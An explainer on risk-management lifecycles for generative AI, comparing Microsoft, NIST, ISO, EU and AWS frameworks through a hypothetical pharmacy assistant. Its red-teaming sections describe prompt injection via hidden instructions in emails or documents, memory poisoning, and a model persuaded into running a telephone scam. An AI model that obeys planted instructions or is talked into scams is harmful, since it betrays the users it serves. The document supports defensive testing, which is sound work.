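# Generative AI development lifecycles: red-teaming, measurement, mitigation and operational oversight

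## What a generative AI development lifecycle is

A generative AI development lifecycle is a repeated sequence of stages for building and running a generative AI system while managing its risks. Generative AI systems produce new text, images, code or other material in response to a request. Many run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. Developers look for ways the system could do harm, estimate how often each harm occurs, add safeguards, release the system, monitor it in use, and begin again. Microsoft teaches the best-known version in its training courses and attributes it to its own engineering teams. In that version, developers define the use case, then map, measure, mitigate and operate, with "govern" spanning the last four stages.

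Ordinary software also goes through design, testing, release and maintenance. Generative systems have their own lifecycle mainly because the usual way of testing software, comparing an output with the correct one, works badly on them.

### Models, applications and the organisations behind them

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) sorts AI technology into three layers: models, platform services and applications. A model is a trained network, such as MAI-Image-2, which turns written descriptions into pictures. A platform service provides tools for building on models, such as those for fine-tuning, evaluation, memory and access control. An application is the product people use, such as Copilot Health, where they can share their symptoms and health records with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email or a web browser,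 can appear at any layer.

The layers matter because risk depends on how a model is used as well as on the model itself. Microsoft notes that when a system summarises text, an inaccuracy does more harm in a doctor's notes than in an online article. Safeguards also belong to different layers. Microsoft places the model's safety training and the filters around it in the platform, which many applications share, while the written instructions, source documents and user interface vary by application.

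A developer builds a model or an application, and a deployer puts it to use. Microsoft's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, now has a separate chapter for each role, and the deployer's is new. According to Microsoft, deployers who buy a ready-made AI service still have to train their users, set usage policies and make sure somebody reviews the outputs.

A hypothetical pharmacy chain offers an assistant that answers questions about medicines in 20,000 conversations a day, and the assistant sometimes gives unsafe dosing advice. The chain rents a language model through a cloud platform, writes instructions for it and connects it to a library of medicine leaflets. The chain is therefore both the developer and the deployer of the application, while another company developed the model from data the chain has never seen. At this volume, even a mistake that occurred in one conversation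 out of 10,000 would reach two customers a day.

### Why generative systems are hard to assure

To test a system, an engineer needs a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output passes or fails. For a payroll program, the oracle is the correct sum. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, argues that testers lack such an oracle for language models because outputs are open-ended, one question can have several valid answers, and small changes in wording or context can alter the result. Even human reviewers may disagree about what is correct. For agents, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the tester has to accept a range of answers and still catch the bad ones, which may read just as fluently.

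The inputs are as unpredictable as the outputs. Users make typing errors, write in dialect, write while upset, and leave out what they assume is obvious. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) concludes that full test coverage is impractical. A web form can reject a date in the wrong format, but the pharmacy's assistant has to interpret messages like "can my little one have the pink stuff again, had some at lunch".

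Answers also vary from run to run. Developers can set a model's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. But Commey (2026) points out in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* that the same prompt may still produce slightly different outputs, because of rounding in the hardware and the way servers batch requests. One passed test therefore shows that the assistant can answer a dosing question safely, not that it always will, so testers have to estimate how often it does.

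All this stems from a missing specification. Nobody at the pharmacy chain has written down, for every medicine and every customer, whether the assistant should answer, refuse, or first ask about kidney disease, and what users expect of a good answer depends on the situation. Terragni's partial remedy is metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. Rephrasing a question about paracetamol should not change the maximum dose in the answer, and a tester can check that without knowing the correct dose. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 such tests on three language models and found violations in 18% of them on average. When the researchers examined 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. The rest were artefacts, such as paraphrases that had changed the meaning, so the method reduces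 the work of testing but somebody still has to judge the results.

The developer's own code determines only part of a generative AI system's behaviour. Changing the model, the prompt, the documents the system retrieves or the tools it can operate may also change its answers. Commey notes that model providers often update their products, sometimes without announcing a new version. According to Microsoft's report, the risk from agents comes from how people combine models and tools, what permissions an agent holds, and what it has stored in memory from earlier use. Faults are also harder to repair than in conventional software, where a failed test usually leads an engineer to a particular piece of code. The cause of a bad answer may lie somewhere among billions of numerical parameters.

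The pharmacy chain still needs ordinary security measures such as access controls, encryption and network monitoring, which Microsoft describes as "deterministic". The lifecycle deals with the probabilistic problems that remain once those measures are in place.

### The loop, stage by stage

Microsoft's guidance for customers of its Azure OpenAI service is the fullest account of what passes from stage to stage.

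- Defining the use case starts from a business idea and whatever the team knows about the likely users. It should end in a description of what the system is for, who will use it and in what setting.
- Map starts from that description and from the known abilities and limits of the chosen model. The team comes out with a written list of risks, ranked by such things as likely frequency and severity.
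- Measure starts from the ranked list, for which the team writes test inputs likely to provoke each risk and definitions of what counts as a failure. It ends with a repeatable method of measurement and a first set of results.
- Mitigate starts from those results, and the team adds safeguards in layers, from the choice of model to the design of the screen. Since the team then measures again, the product of the stage is an altered system plus fresh figures for it.
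- Operate starts from the safeguarded system, its figures, and plans for release, for incidents and for withdrawing the system quickly. Out of it come user feedback, incident reports and telemetry (automatic records of how the system behaves in use), which the team uses to revise the list of risks.
- Govern has no place in the order: company principles, laws and lessons from earlier projects go into it. Policies, assigned responsibilities and required reviews come out, and they bind the teams at every stage.

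In a first pass at the invented pharmacy, the team might begin with threat modelling, using the assistant's design to work out who or what could make it fail, and how. One threat they identify is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the assistant will read, hoping to override the pharmacy chain's own instructions. Testers then begin red-teaming, which means attacking the running assistant to find failures. They discover that when a parent gives a child's weight in pounds, the assistant sometimes treats the number as kilograms and recommends more than twice the right dose.

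Nobody can tell from that transcript alone whether the error happens once a month or fifty times a day. So the team writes a large set of dosing questions, collects the assistant's answers, and asks pharmacists to score each answer for severity. The defect rate is the share of answers whose score reaches a set threshold. Because pharmacists are expensive, an automated grader (an AI model or classifier that scores another system's outputs) may do most of the scoring once the team has checked its scores against the pharmacists'.

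The team now instructs the assistant to confirm the unit of weight and adds a filter that holds back doses above a limit. The second measurement gives a lower defect rate, but not zero. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. The release gate is a review of whether the chain can accept that risk, and the assistant must pass it before reaching more users. If it passes, the chain begins a phased release, offering the assistant first to customers of a few branches and widening access as evidence from use comes in.

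The names of the stages vary more than the activities themselves. Microsoft's *Plan a responsible generative AI solution* calls the first stage "identify" instead of "map". Newer Microsoft guidance, written for agents, regroups the activities as "discover", "protect" and "govern". The 2026 report uses "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage", following the US government's NIST AI Risk Management Framework, and adds release and post-release stages. All of these documents are Microsoft's descriptions of its own method, written partly for customers for its tools, so they are good evidence of what it recommends but weaker evidence of how closely its teams follow those recommendations.

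### Why the stages repeat

A measurement describes the system as it was on the day of the test. The pharmacy chain measured its assistant's defect rate on one version of a provider's model, so if the provider replaces that version, the chain no longer knows the assistant's defect rate.

Intended improvements can do the same damage. Commey tested two small open models on sets of thirty cases, using several versions of the prompt. Stricter instructions about output format helped both models extract data accurately. But on a different task, answering from supplied documents with proper citations, one of the models, Qwen 2.5, fell from 26 passes out of 30 to 9 when Commey added a set of generic rules to the end of the user's prompt. This shows that a sensible-looking change can undo an earlier result. The thirty cases were expanded by formula from a smaller handwritten set and are too few to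 establish how often this happens in general, and larger models may well be less susceptible.

Microsoft had a milder form of the problem with its image generator MAI-Image-1. Reviewers noticed that the model might draw children when a prompt only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the safety filter more sensitive, which also made it block some harmless requests. The company judged the tradeoff worthwhile, but anyone relying on earlier figures for how often the filter blocked harmless requests would have needed new ones.

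New kinds of use can make test results out of date even if the system hasn't changed. People ask more than 50 million health questions a day across Microsoft's consumer products, which include a search engine and a general-purpose assistant. When the company built Copilot Health for such questions, it carried out a new risk review and listed missing context among the risks. A user who mentions calf pain may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight, and without that detail a factually correct answer can be unsafe. A test of general helpfulness could easily miss this risk.

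Terragni advises rerunning tests whenever the model, the prompt or the setting changes. Commey suggests a suite of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run on every change. Suites of that size catch large regressions but miss rare ones. If the test questions resembled ordinary traffic, an error that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would show up in about one run in fifty of a 200-question suite. The pharmacy would learn of it sooner from its customers, so the next round of mapping has to include what monitoring finds after deployment.

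### Earlier loops

The circular form is much older than AI. *Circling Back* (Moen and Norman, 2010) traces it to the statistician Walter Shewhart, who in 1939 arranged the three steps of mass production (specification, production, inspection) in a circle instead of a line. Shewhart compared them to framing a hypothesis, running an experiment and testing the hypothesis. W. Edwards Deming, who had edited Shewhart's lectures, taught a four-step version in Japan in 1950: design the product, make it, sell it, then test it in service and find out what users think. Japanese executives reworked this into plan-do-check-act, now a standard cycle in quality management. Deming disowned the result, calling it a "corruption" in a letter of 1990, and preferred plan-do-study-act. Deming wanted teams to use the third step to work out what they had learned, and warned that "check" in English means "to hold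 back".

*A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (Boehm, 1988) added risk to the software version of the loop. Many projects at the time followed the "waterfall" model, in which a team writes full requirements before designing and completes the design before coding. Boehm had seen this produce elaborate specifications of things nobody yet understood, followed by large amounts of unusable code. In the spiral model, the team starts each cycle by setting out objectives, alternatives and constraints. It then identifies the main sources of risk, reduces them by building a prototype, running a simulation or questioning users, and chooses the next step based on the risks that remain. Each cycle ends with a review, and the parties concerned commit to the plan for the next one. Once the software is in use, experience with it usually suggests improvements, which start a new spiral.

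Microsoft's loop has the same structure as Boehm's, with two differences. First, Boehm's risks were mostly risks to the project. In his worked example, a productivity system for the engineering company TRW, the main worry was that the firm would spend a lot and gain little. The pharmacy's main risk is to a customer, who might take the wrong dose. Second, Boehm's prototypes could settle a question about performance or a user interface well enough for the team to build on the answer, whereas the pharmacy has to answer its question about dosing again each time the model changes.

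## What the main frameworks prescribe

Microsoft's loop is one of several published methods for managing the risks of generative AI. Others come from government agencies, standards bodies, academics and other cloud companies. Several use the terms "map", "measure" and "manage", which makes them look more alike than they are. They differ most in who has to follow them and in how much they leave to the company's judgement.

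### The NIST framework and its profiles

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 under a 2020 law. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) presents the framework as a voluntary resource for organisations of any size in any sector. NIST does not certify or inspect the companies that use it.

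NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. These are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, nearly all of which describe results rather than tasks. One result under map is that the organisation has determined and documented its risk tolerance, or how much risk it is willing to accept. An organisation could do that in a one-page memo or after a year of research. Once governance is in place, organisations may carry out the functions in any order and select the categories that suit them, although NIST expects most to start with map.

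Under the map function, a company describes what the system is for, who will use it, the limits of its knowledge and how people will oversee it. It also estimates the likelihood and size of each possible effect, good or bad. The company should then know enough to make an initial decision about whether to build or deploy the system.

Under measure, the company starts with the most serious risks, tests the system in conditions similar to real use, and involves assessors who did not build it. If it cannot or will not measure a risk, it should document that. Under manage, the company decides whether to go ahead, responds to each high-priority risk, and records the residual risk to end users and to any business that acquires the system. It also prepares to monitor the system, switch it off and handle incidents. Govern covers supporting arrangements, such as an inventory of AI systems, executives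 who take responsibility for risk decisions, and a procedure for retiring systems safely.

The most demanding result in the core, listed under measure, is that the company demonstrates that the system is safe, can fail safely, and has a residual risk no greater than the company's risk tolerance. But the company sets that tolerance itself. Suppose the pharmacy chain tolerates one dangerous dosing answer in 10,000 conversations, and a competitor of the same size tolerates one in a million. The chain would expect up to two such answers a day and the competitor up to one every fifty days, yet both could truthfully report their residual risk as within tolerance.

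NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies or settings through "profiles". *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, and suggests actions for many of the core's subcategories. These actions are much more specific than the core. For example, NIST advises companies to keep the people who run red-teaming and similar exercises separate from those developing the same model, and to send test results to whoever can approve release. It also suggests recording the underlying model and version that each system uses. If a provider announced a new version, the pharmacy chain could then look up which of its systems to test again.

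Two of the suggested actions directly concern release. Companies should set minimum thresholds for approving deployment and have a plan for halting a system that poses an unacceptable risk. NIST again lets each company choose the threshold values. The profile's suggested actions cluster around the four topics that its public working group concentrated on: governance, pre-deployment testing, incident disclosure, and provenance (establishing where a piece of content came from). Some subcategories have no suggested actions.

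*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), written at the University of California, Berkeley, is stricter than NIST's framework and is meant for developers of the largest models. It names a minimum set of steps, whereas NIST lets companies choose among its categories. Under the profile, developers should set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks, use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities, and track important risks even when nobody can yet measure them. They should make go/no-go decisions before major stages of development or investment as well as before deployment, so they can decide whether to continue before an expensive training run. The profile also quotes NIST's guidance that development and deployment should stop if, for instance, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks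 are present.

Barrett and colleagues also recommend how companies should divide the work. An organisation should take on a task if it has enough information and ability to act usefully, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. In the pharmacy's case, the model's developer would test whether the model helps people make weapons, while the pharmacy chain would check the doses. The group has no power over developers, so all of this is advice, but outsiders can use it as a list for judging a developer's conduct.

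### The 2026 draft and "super intelligence"

NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment on 9 December 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the US government now uses for AI of every kind, although researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to adopt the term but left the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

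The day after the order, NIST edited its general web page on AI, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, uses the term in the same way. Its framework for bank examiners, OCC (2026), covers the "super intelligence" that banks use for credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service. The pharmacy's assistant would also count.

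The framework's name has therefore changed more than the technology it covers. NIST's diagram for the draft still shows the four functions of govern, map, measure and manage. The revision is also subject to a July 2025 instruction in the White House's AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Version 1.0 has a whole category under govern on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, so the instruction affects the framework's structure as well as its wording. Version 2.0 is still a draft, so version 1.0 remains the latest finished edition.

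### Rules and advice from cloud companies

Unlike NIST's framework, Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is mandatory for the company's own teams. Microsoft introduced it in 2019 and rebuilt it for 2026 around the developer and deployer roles and the three layers of technology.

Each layer has core requirements that always apply. The first is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether its capabilities or uses call for further risk assessment. If they do, the team must also meet scenario requirements, which Microsoft has written for cases such as agents, the most capable models and "sensitive interactions". Sensitive interactions cover open-ended conversation in which the system remembers users and adapts to them across sessions. Teams building such systems must prevent them from behaving as if they were human, set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, and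 give young people stronger protection.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) says the split is meant to let the company revise scenario requirements as capabilities and risks change while the core stays in place. This depends on teams sorting their products correctly at the start, because a team that overlooked its product's memory feature could miss the rules for memory. To reduce such errors, Microsoft's review system now asks employees a small set of factual questions and assigns requirements from the answers, with added quality checks.

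The deployer chapter applies when Microsoft uses another company's AI application, whether for its employees or in its own products and websites. The team first checks whether the use is restricted, in which case it cannot go ahead, or a "Sensitive Use", which needs further review. It then studies the developer's documentation and records the intended use and known limitations in an internal registry. Next it assesses the risks of this use, adds safeguards, and documents the residual risk and the reasons for proceeding. A reviewer can later check whether those reasons still hold, for example after the developer updates the application. Once the application is running, the team monitors it and, where appropriate, reports problems to the developer.

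AWS's *Generative AI lifecycle* instead gives customers of Amazon's cloud-computing division advice on building a system that works well at a reasonable cost. AWS counts seven phases but names six: scoping, model selection, model customisation, development and integration, deployment, and continuous improvement. During scoping, the customer asks whether generative AI suits the business problem, what it will cost and how to measure success. The customer then selects a model based on factors such as accuracy, speed and price. In the final phase, the customer tracks the accuracy, toxicity and coherence of the outputs and gathers user feedback.

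AWS has customers draw up a risk profile during scoping and add guardrails during integration. But it does not mention red-teaming or include a review at which somebody could refuse to release a finished system. The pharmacy chain could complete every phase and launch a fast, popular assistant without anyone having tried to make it fail.

### Documents an outsider can check

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, concerns the organisation more than any single product. It requires a company to have an AI policy, a process for assessing and treating risks, assessments of how its systems affect people and society, internal audits, and regular reviews by top management. The company must also write a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has chosen and justifies any it has left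 out. The standard follows the plan-do-check-act cycle, and a company can pay an independent auditor to certify that it meets the requirements.

Microsoft holds this certification for a range of products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. The certificate is evidence that the company runs a process for managing risk. It does not include a defect rate, and a certified company could still release a poor system if it had followed its process and judged the risk acceptable.

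ISO/IEC 5338, also from 2023, is closer to an engineering lifecycle. It adapts existing systems and software engineering standards to AI and adds processes for acquiring knowledge, preparing data and "continuous validation", in which the developer keeps checking after deployment that the system still performs as intended, since the data it encounters may have changed. The standard specifies which activities a project needs but doesn't define an acceptable level of risk.

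The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most legal weight of these documents. The European Commission published it in July 2025 to help model providers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Signing is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

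A signatory writes a framework for handling systemic risks. It has to consider at least four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers, evaluates the model, compares the results with the tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model, including its reasons for going ahead, and must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The pharmacy chain would have no duties under this chapter, although the company that supplies its model might. The chapter would also do little about a wrong dose of paracetamol, because it covers systemic risks rather than serious risks to individual customers.

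### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Where red-teaming sits | Is release a stage of its own? | Are thresholds set? | What triggers a repeat | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework 1.0 | Not named in the core | No, a decision within manage | By the company, as its risk tolerance | Regular reviews; changes in context, capabilities or risks | Yes |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Govern, map and measure | No, an approval under govern | By the company, as minimum criteria for approval | Regular testing; fine-tuning; use in a new field | Yes |
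| Microsoft Standard (2026) | Mainly measure; findings also feed map | Yes, with a central review | Risk must fall to "an acceptable level" | Monitoring, incidents and user feedback | No, for Microsoft's teams |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not prescribed | No, a control on deployment | By the company, as risk criteria | Planned intervals; significant changes; audit findings | Yes, though customers may demand a certificate |
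| ISO/IEC 5338 | Not prescribed; would fall under verification and validation | Yes, called "transition" | By the company | Results of continuous validation | Yes |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Among the methods for evaluating models | No, a decision on whether the risk is acceptable | By the company, as risk tiers the regulator can see | Points fixed in advance; changes that undermine the earlier assessment | Signing is; the AI Act's duties are not |
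| Barrett and colleagues (Berkeley) | Measure | No, go/no-go decisions at several points | By the company, to prevent unacceptable risks | Each major stage of development or investment | Yes |
| AWS lifecycle | Not mentioned | Yes, as a technical rollout | By the customer, as measures of success | User feedback, performance data and changing needs | Yes |

None of these documents sets a maximum defect rate for all systems. General documents could hardly do so, because a rate that is harmless for spelling mistakes would be intolerable for errors that lead to overdoses. So the company with a commercial interest in releasing a system usually also decides how safe it must be. The EU's arrangement limits that freedom more than the others do, because a regulator can compare a provider's decision with the tiers the provider wrote down.

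Some triggers for repeating an assessment are easier to apply than others. If the guidance is to test "regularly", the pharmacy chain has to decide whether that means every week or every year. Fine-tuning a model or moving it into a new field is a definite event, so a manager can check afterwards whether the team repeated its assessment. NIST's profile also suggests warning systems that detect when people start using a system in a new field. The pharmacy chain might need one if customers began asking its assistant about medicines for their dogs.

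### Where similar names mislead

NIST's "manage" function largely overlaps with the "mitigate" and "operate" stages in Microsoft's customer guidance, since it includes both safeguards and plans for incidents. But NIST also puts the decision on whether to proceed under manage, and lists four possible responses to a risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. A pharmacy team at the mitigate stage would respond to the confusion between pounds and kilograms by looking for a better instruction or filter. A team working from NIST's list might also consider avoiding the risk by sending every question about children's doses to a pharmacist. NIST also asks companies to consider alternatives that do not use AI. Some of what Microsoft calls operating falls outside manage, because NIST lists monitoring a system's behaviour in production under "measure".

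Microsoft's 2026 report takes the term "manage" from NIST but uses it to mean implementing mitigations, and covers release separately. Its "manage" is therefore closer to the older "mitigate" than to NIST's function of the same name.

"Measure" can also mean two things. In Microsoft's customer guidance, measuring produces figures such as a defect rate. NIST accepts qualitative methods as well, and its generative AI profile places some red-teaming under measure. Two companies could therefore both report that they had measured dosing errors when one had estimated how often they occurred and the other had listed conversations that went wrong. NIST advises against generalising about a system's performance from narrow or anecdotal assessments, so a careful reader of the profile would not treat such a list as an estimate.

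The last two names, "deployment" and "release", refer to different points in the process. In AWS's deployment phase, engineers move the system onto the infrastructure that will serve real users and prepare to roll it back quickly if something breaks, so the service is running by the end of the phase. Microsoft's release stage is a review of whether to make the system available, and the team may still have to change the product before anyone outside can use it.

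## Finding risks: impact assessment, threat modelling and red-teaming

In the map stage, a team describes the use and the people affected, lists possible harms, works out from the design how each could happen, attacks the running system (red-teaming), and ranks what it has found. The first three steps need little more than a few meetings, and the team can start them before writing any code. Red-teaming comes later because it needs a running system.

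### Describing the use and the people affected

An impact assessment is a written account of what a system is for, whom it could affect and how. The 2022 version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard required teams to complete one early, typically while defining the product, and to get any necessary approvals before development started. Teams had to update it at least once a year, whenever they added an intended use, and before each new release stage.

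The assessment is a form. For each intended use, Microsoft has teams explain how the system would solve the problem, then list the stakeholders and the possible benefits and harms for each. Repeating this for every use is tedious, but the answers can differ a lot. The pharmacy chain's model could answer customers' questions or help pharmacists check prescriptions, and a pharmacist would probably notice a wrong dose that a customer might miss. In its guide to the form, Microsoft warns that some parts require teamwork, including the intended uses, the stakeholder list and the possible harms. Other organisations use the form too. New Zealand's government released one example, *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, under its Official Information Act.

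A list of stakeholders should include people who are affected by the system but never use it. Microsoft's *Harms modeling* guidance highlights groups that often suffer unusual or disproportionate effects, such as children and older adults, and also allows places such as historic buildings to count as stakeholders. At the pharmacy, the person who types the question may not be the one who takes the medicine, and the person harmed most could be a two-year-old who never uses the assistant.

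The harms that teams list depend on the product. For its image generators, Microsoft concentrated on explicit violence, nudity and child safety. Its list for MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose model, was broader and included cyber misuse and risks from agents. Microsoft also keeps a central catalogue of dozens of risks, which helps teams remember known risks, but they have to study their own designs to find unfamiliar ones.

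### Modelling threats from the design

Engineers used threat modelling on ordinary software long before generative AI. Much of that work assumes that a program treats whatever outsiders type as data. For example, a well-built web form stores a command typed into the "name" box as a name instead of running it. A language model, however, receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. As Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains, the model may therefore treat a sentence in somebody else's document as an instruction.

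Attackers also have more ways into an AI system. Microsoft (2026) extended its Security Development Lifecycle, its method for building secure software, to cover AI, and listed prompts, plugins, retrieved data, model updates, stored memory and external interfaces as possible entry points. Training data needs protection as well. In one of Microsoft's hypothetical examples, an attacker tampers with the data for a model that checks people's identity, so that it accepts a picture of a raccoon wearing a monocle and lets anyone with the picture log in.

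Microsoft advises teams to start by identifying what they want to protect, including users' safety and trust as well as databases and passwords, and deciding what the system must never do. They should then trace how the system actually works, since this may differ from the design documents. This includes where each part of the prompt comes from, which tools the model can operate, and where a person has to approve an action. Then they should consider who might attack the system and what the attacker would want.

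Teams also have to consider accidents. People may overestimate the system, use it for something its designers never intended, or accept a wrong answer because the error is hard to spot. Microsoft advises rethinking any feature that a team cannot defend without unacceptable harm to someone.

The pharmacy chain might decide that its system must never recommend more than the maximum dose in the leaflet. While tracing where the text in the prompt comes from, the team might discover that several outside suppliers can edit the leaflet library, so an attacker who got into one supplier's account could hide instructions there. The most likely accident is that a tired parent asks about a child's medicine, leaves out a relevant detail, and believes the answer.

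Agents need a longer analysis because they take actions as well as answer questions. Microsoft now has its teams look for four further kinds of failure: tool misuse, where an agent uses a legitimate tool for a harmful purpose; permission escalation, where it gains access it should not have; memory poisoning, where it later treats false information planted in its memory as true; and cross-agent interference, where one agent disrupts another's work. More than 3,000 of the company's engineers attended workshops on the method.

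A threat model has to cover more than a single conversation because of attacks such as memory poisoning. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) explains that an attack on a system without memory has to succeed in one prompt. If the system has memory, an attacker can plant something today that takes effect weeks later, in a setting where defences are often weaker and the cause is harder to find.

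A threat model is a set of predictions that red-teaming can test. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) recommended the company's first list of agent failures to engineers as an aid to design and threat modelling. The list was based largely on interviews and on threat modelling across the company. Microsoft's red team then spent a year attacking agents already in use. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reports that the results confirmed some predictions, falsified others and led the team to add seven categories. The team often found memory poisoning, but the most consistent failure was in the step where a human is supposed to approve the agent's actions, a safeguard many designers rely on. Microsoft describes these frequencies only as "high" or "very high", without counts, so they show what its testers found repeatedly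 but not how exposed a typical agent is.

### Scoping and running a red-team exercise

The fullest public account of the method is *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), in which Microsoft's red team describes more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. In 2025, Microsoft carried out more than 100 operations, one and a half times as many as the year before.

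Bullwinkel and colleagues start from the damage they want to prevent and work backwards to the ways somebody could cause it. They narrow the search by asking what the system can do and where people will use it. For instance, a small model may not understand encoded instructions, in which case testing it with them would waste time. They describe each attack in five parts, shown here for the paper's example of an email assistant and for the pharmacy's assistant.

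| Part | Meaning | Email assistant | Pharmacy assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | An assistant that summarises a user's emails | The assistant and its leaflet library |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A scammer | A parent with a feverish child |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods, and the steps for repeating it | Sending an email that contains hidden instructions | Asking ordinary questions on a child's behalf |
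| Weakness | The flaw that makes the failure possible | The model struggles to tell instructions from data | The assistant does not check the unit of weight |
| Impact | The harm that follows | The user clicks a malicious link | The child takes an unsafe dose |

The actor can be an ordinary user as well as an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues imitate both, and think harmful content is probably worse when someone receives it without trying. At the pharmacy, a tester gets safe answers when asking about adults, but unsafe doses appear when the tester asks on behalf of a child, some of them caused by confusion between pounds and kilograms. A team that imitated only malicious users would have missed these errors.

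*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists practical questions for organisers to settle before an exercise begins. Some are about which version of the system the team will attack, which safeguards will be switched on, and what would count as success. Others are about who is on the team, what those people might overlook, and whether they have the time and computing power that a real attacker would have. Organisers also need to settle who will see the report afterwards, who has to fix the problems, and how anyone will know that the fix worked.

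The choice of testers affects what they find. Feffer and colleagues studied six red-teaming exercises on systems such as Bing Chat, GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, including a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Members of the public and paid online workers had limited time, so they tended to look for failures that were easy to produce, and harder ones could go untested. Experts had more time and sometimes worked on models without safety guardrails. When developers used language models as attackers, they judged the answers with classifiers trained on existing collections of offensive text, which covered only certain kinds of offence.

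Microsoft hires outsiders for expertise it lacks. In the year covered by its 2026 report, it worked with ten firms with general experience of AI risk and red-teaming. Another eight firms and government institutes supplied specialist knowledge of severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

The write-up should include the exact steps an engineer needs to reproduce the failure. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product team designs the fix. People outside the company usually learn much less about the failures. Feffer and colleagues found that developers had published examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. In one of those three, the developer released a full set of 38,961 attacks.

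### What people find and what tools find

By 2024, Microsoft had too many products to test entirely by hand. Its red team built PyRIT, a free toolkit that generates variations on a prompt, runs automated attacks and scores the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues use it to cover more possible attacks than people could, and to repeat an attack often enough to see how reliably it works. The automatic scoring is good at simple judgements, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields like medicine and cybersecurity, where the team has needed experts to judge the results. For example, a pharmacy could use such a toolkit to generate ten thousand questions about children's doses overnight, but a pharmacist would still have to check whether the answers were scored correctly.

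Human testers decide which risks matter, combine weaknesses in ways nobody has automated, and notice harms that have no category yet. In one case, Microsoft's testers played distressed users, including one who had lost a loved one and one who spoke of self-harm. No existing scoring guide covered this well, so the team is writing one with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. In another case, testers connected a language model to speech software and found that it could run a telephone-style scam from start to finish once they had persuaded it that nobody would be harmed.

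Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, which take a lot of computation and usually require full access to the model. One model that accepted both text and pictures, for example, was much more vulnerable to attacks through pictures. Some failures had little to do with AI. One video-processing application contained an outdated component with a well-known type of security flaw that could have given an attacker access to internal systems. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

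Microsoft did the final stage of training for its Phi-3.5 models only in English, then tested them in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The models' tendency to refuse harmful requests carried over to the other languages surprisingly well, though this may not hold for languages with less training data.

These are Microsoft's descriptions of its own work. Bullwinkel and colleagues base their recommended division of labour between human testers and automated tools on experience, as they did not compare the two on the same system. They also say that the work never ends and that nobody can guarantee a model is safe. They think the realistic aim is to make attacks cost more than they are worth.

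### Why a failure found is not a failure rate

Finding an unsafe answer shows that the system can produce one, but not how many customers will receive one, because the tester chose questions to provoke unsafe answers and kept using the approaches that worked.

Suppose the tester asks 200 questions about children's doses and gets 30 unsafe answers, a rate of 15% for the tester's own questions. To estimate the danger to customers, the chain also has to know how many of them ask such questions and how they word them. If 400 of the 20,000 daily conversations concern children's doses and 15% of those get unsafe answers, the assistant gives 60 unsafe answers a day. That number might be only one or two if nearly all parents give the weight in kilograms.

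Bullwinkel and colleagues describe two further unknowns. Testers usually can't tell why a prompt worked, so they can't tell which other prompts would work. People may also disagree about whether an answer is harmful, more than they would about whether a stolen password is.

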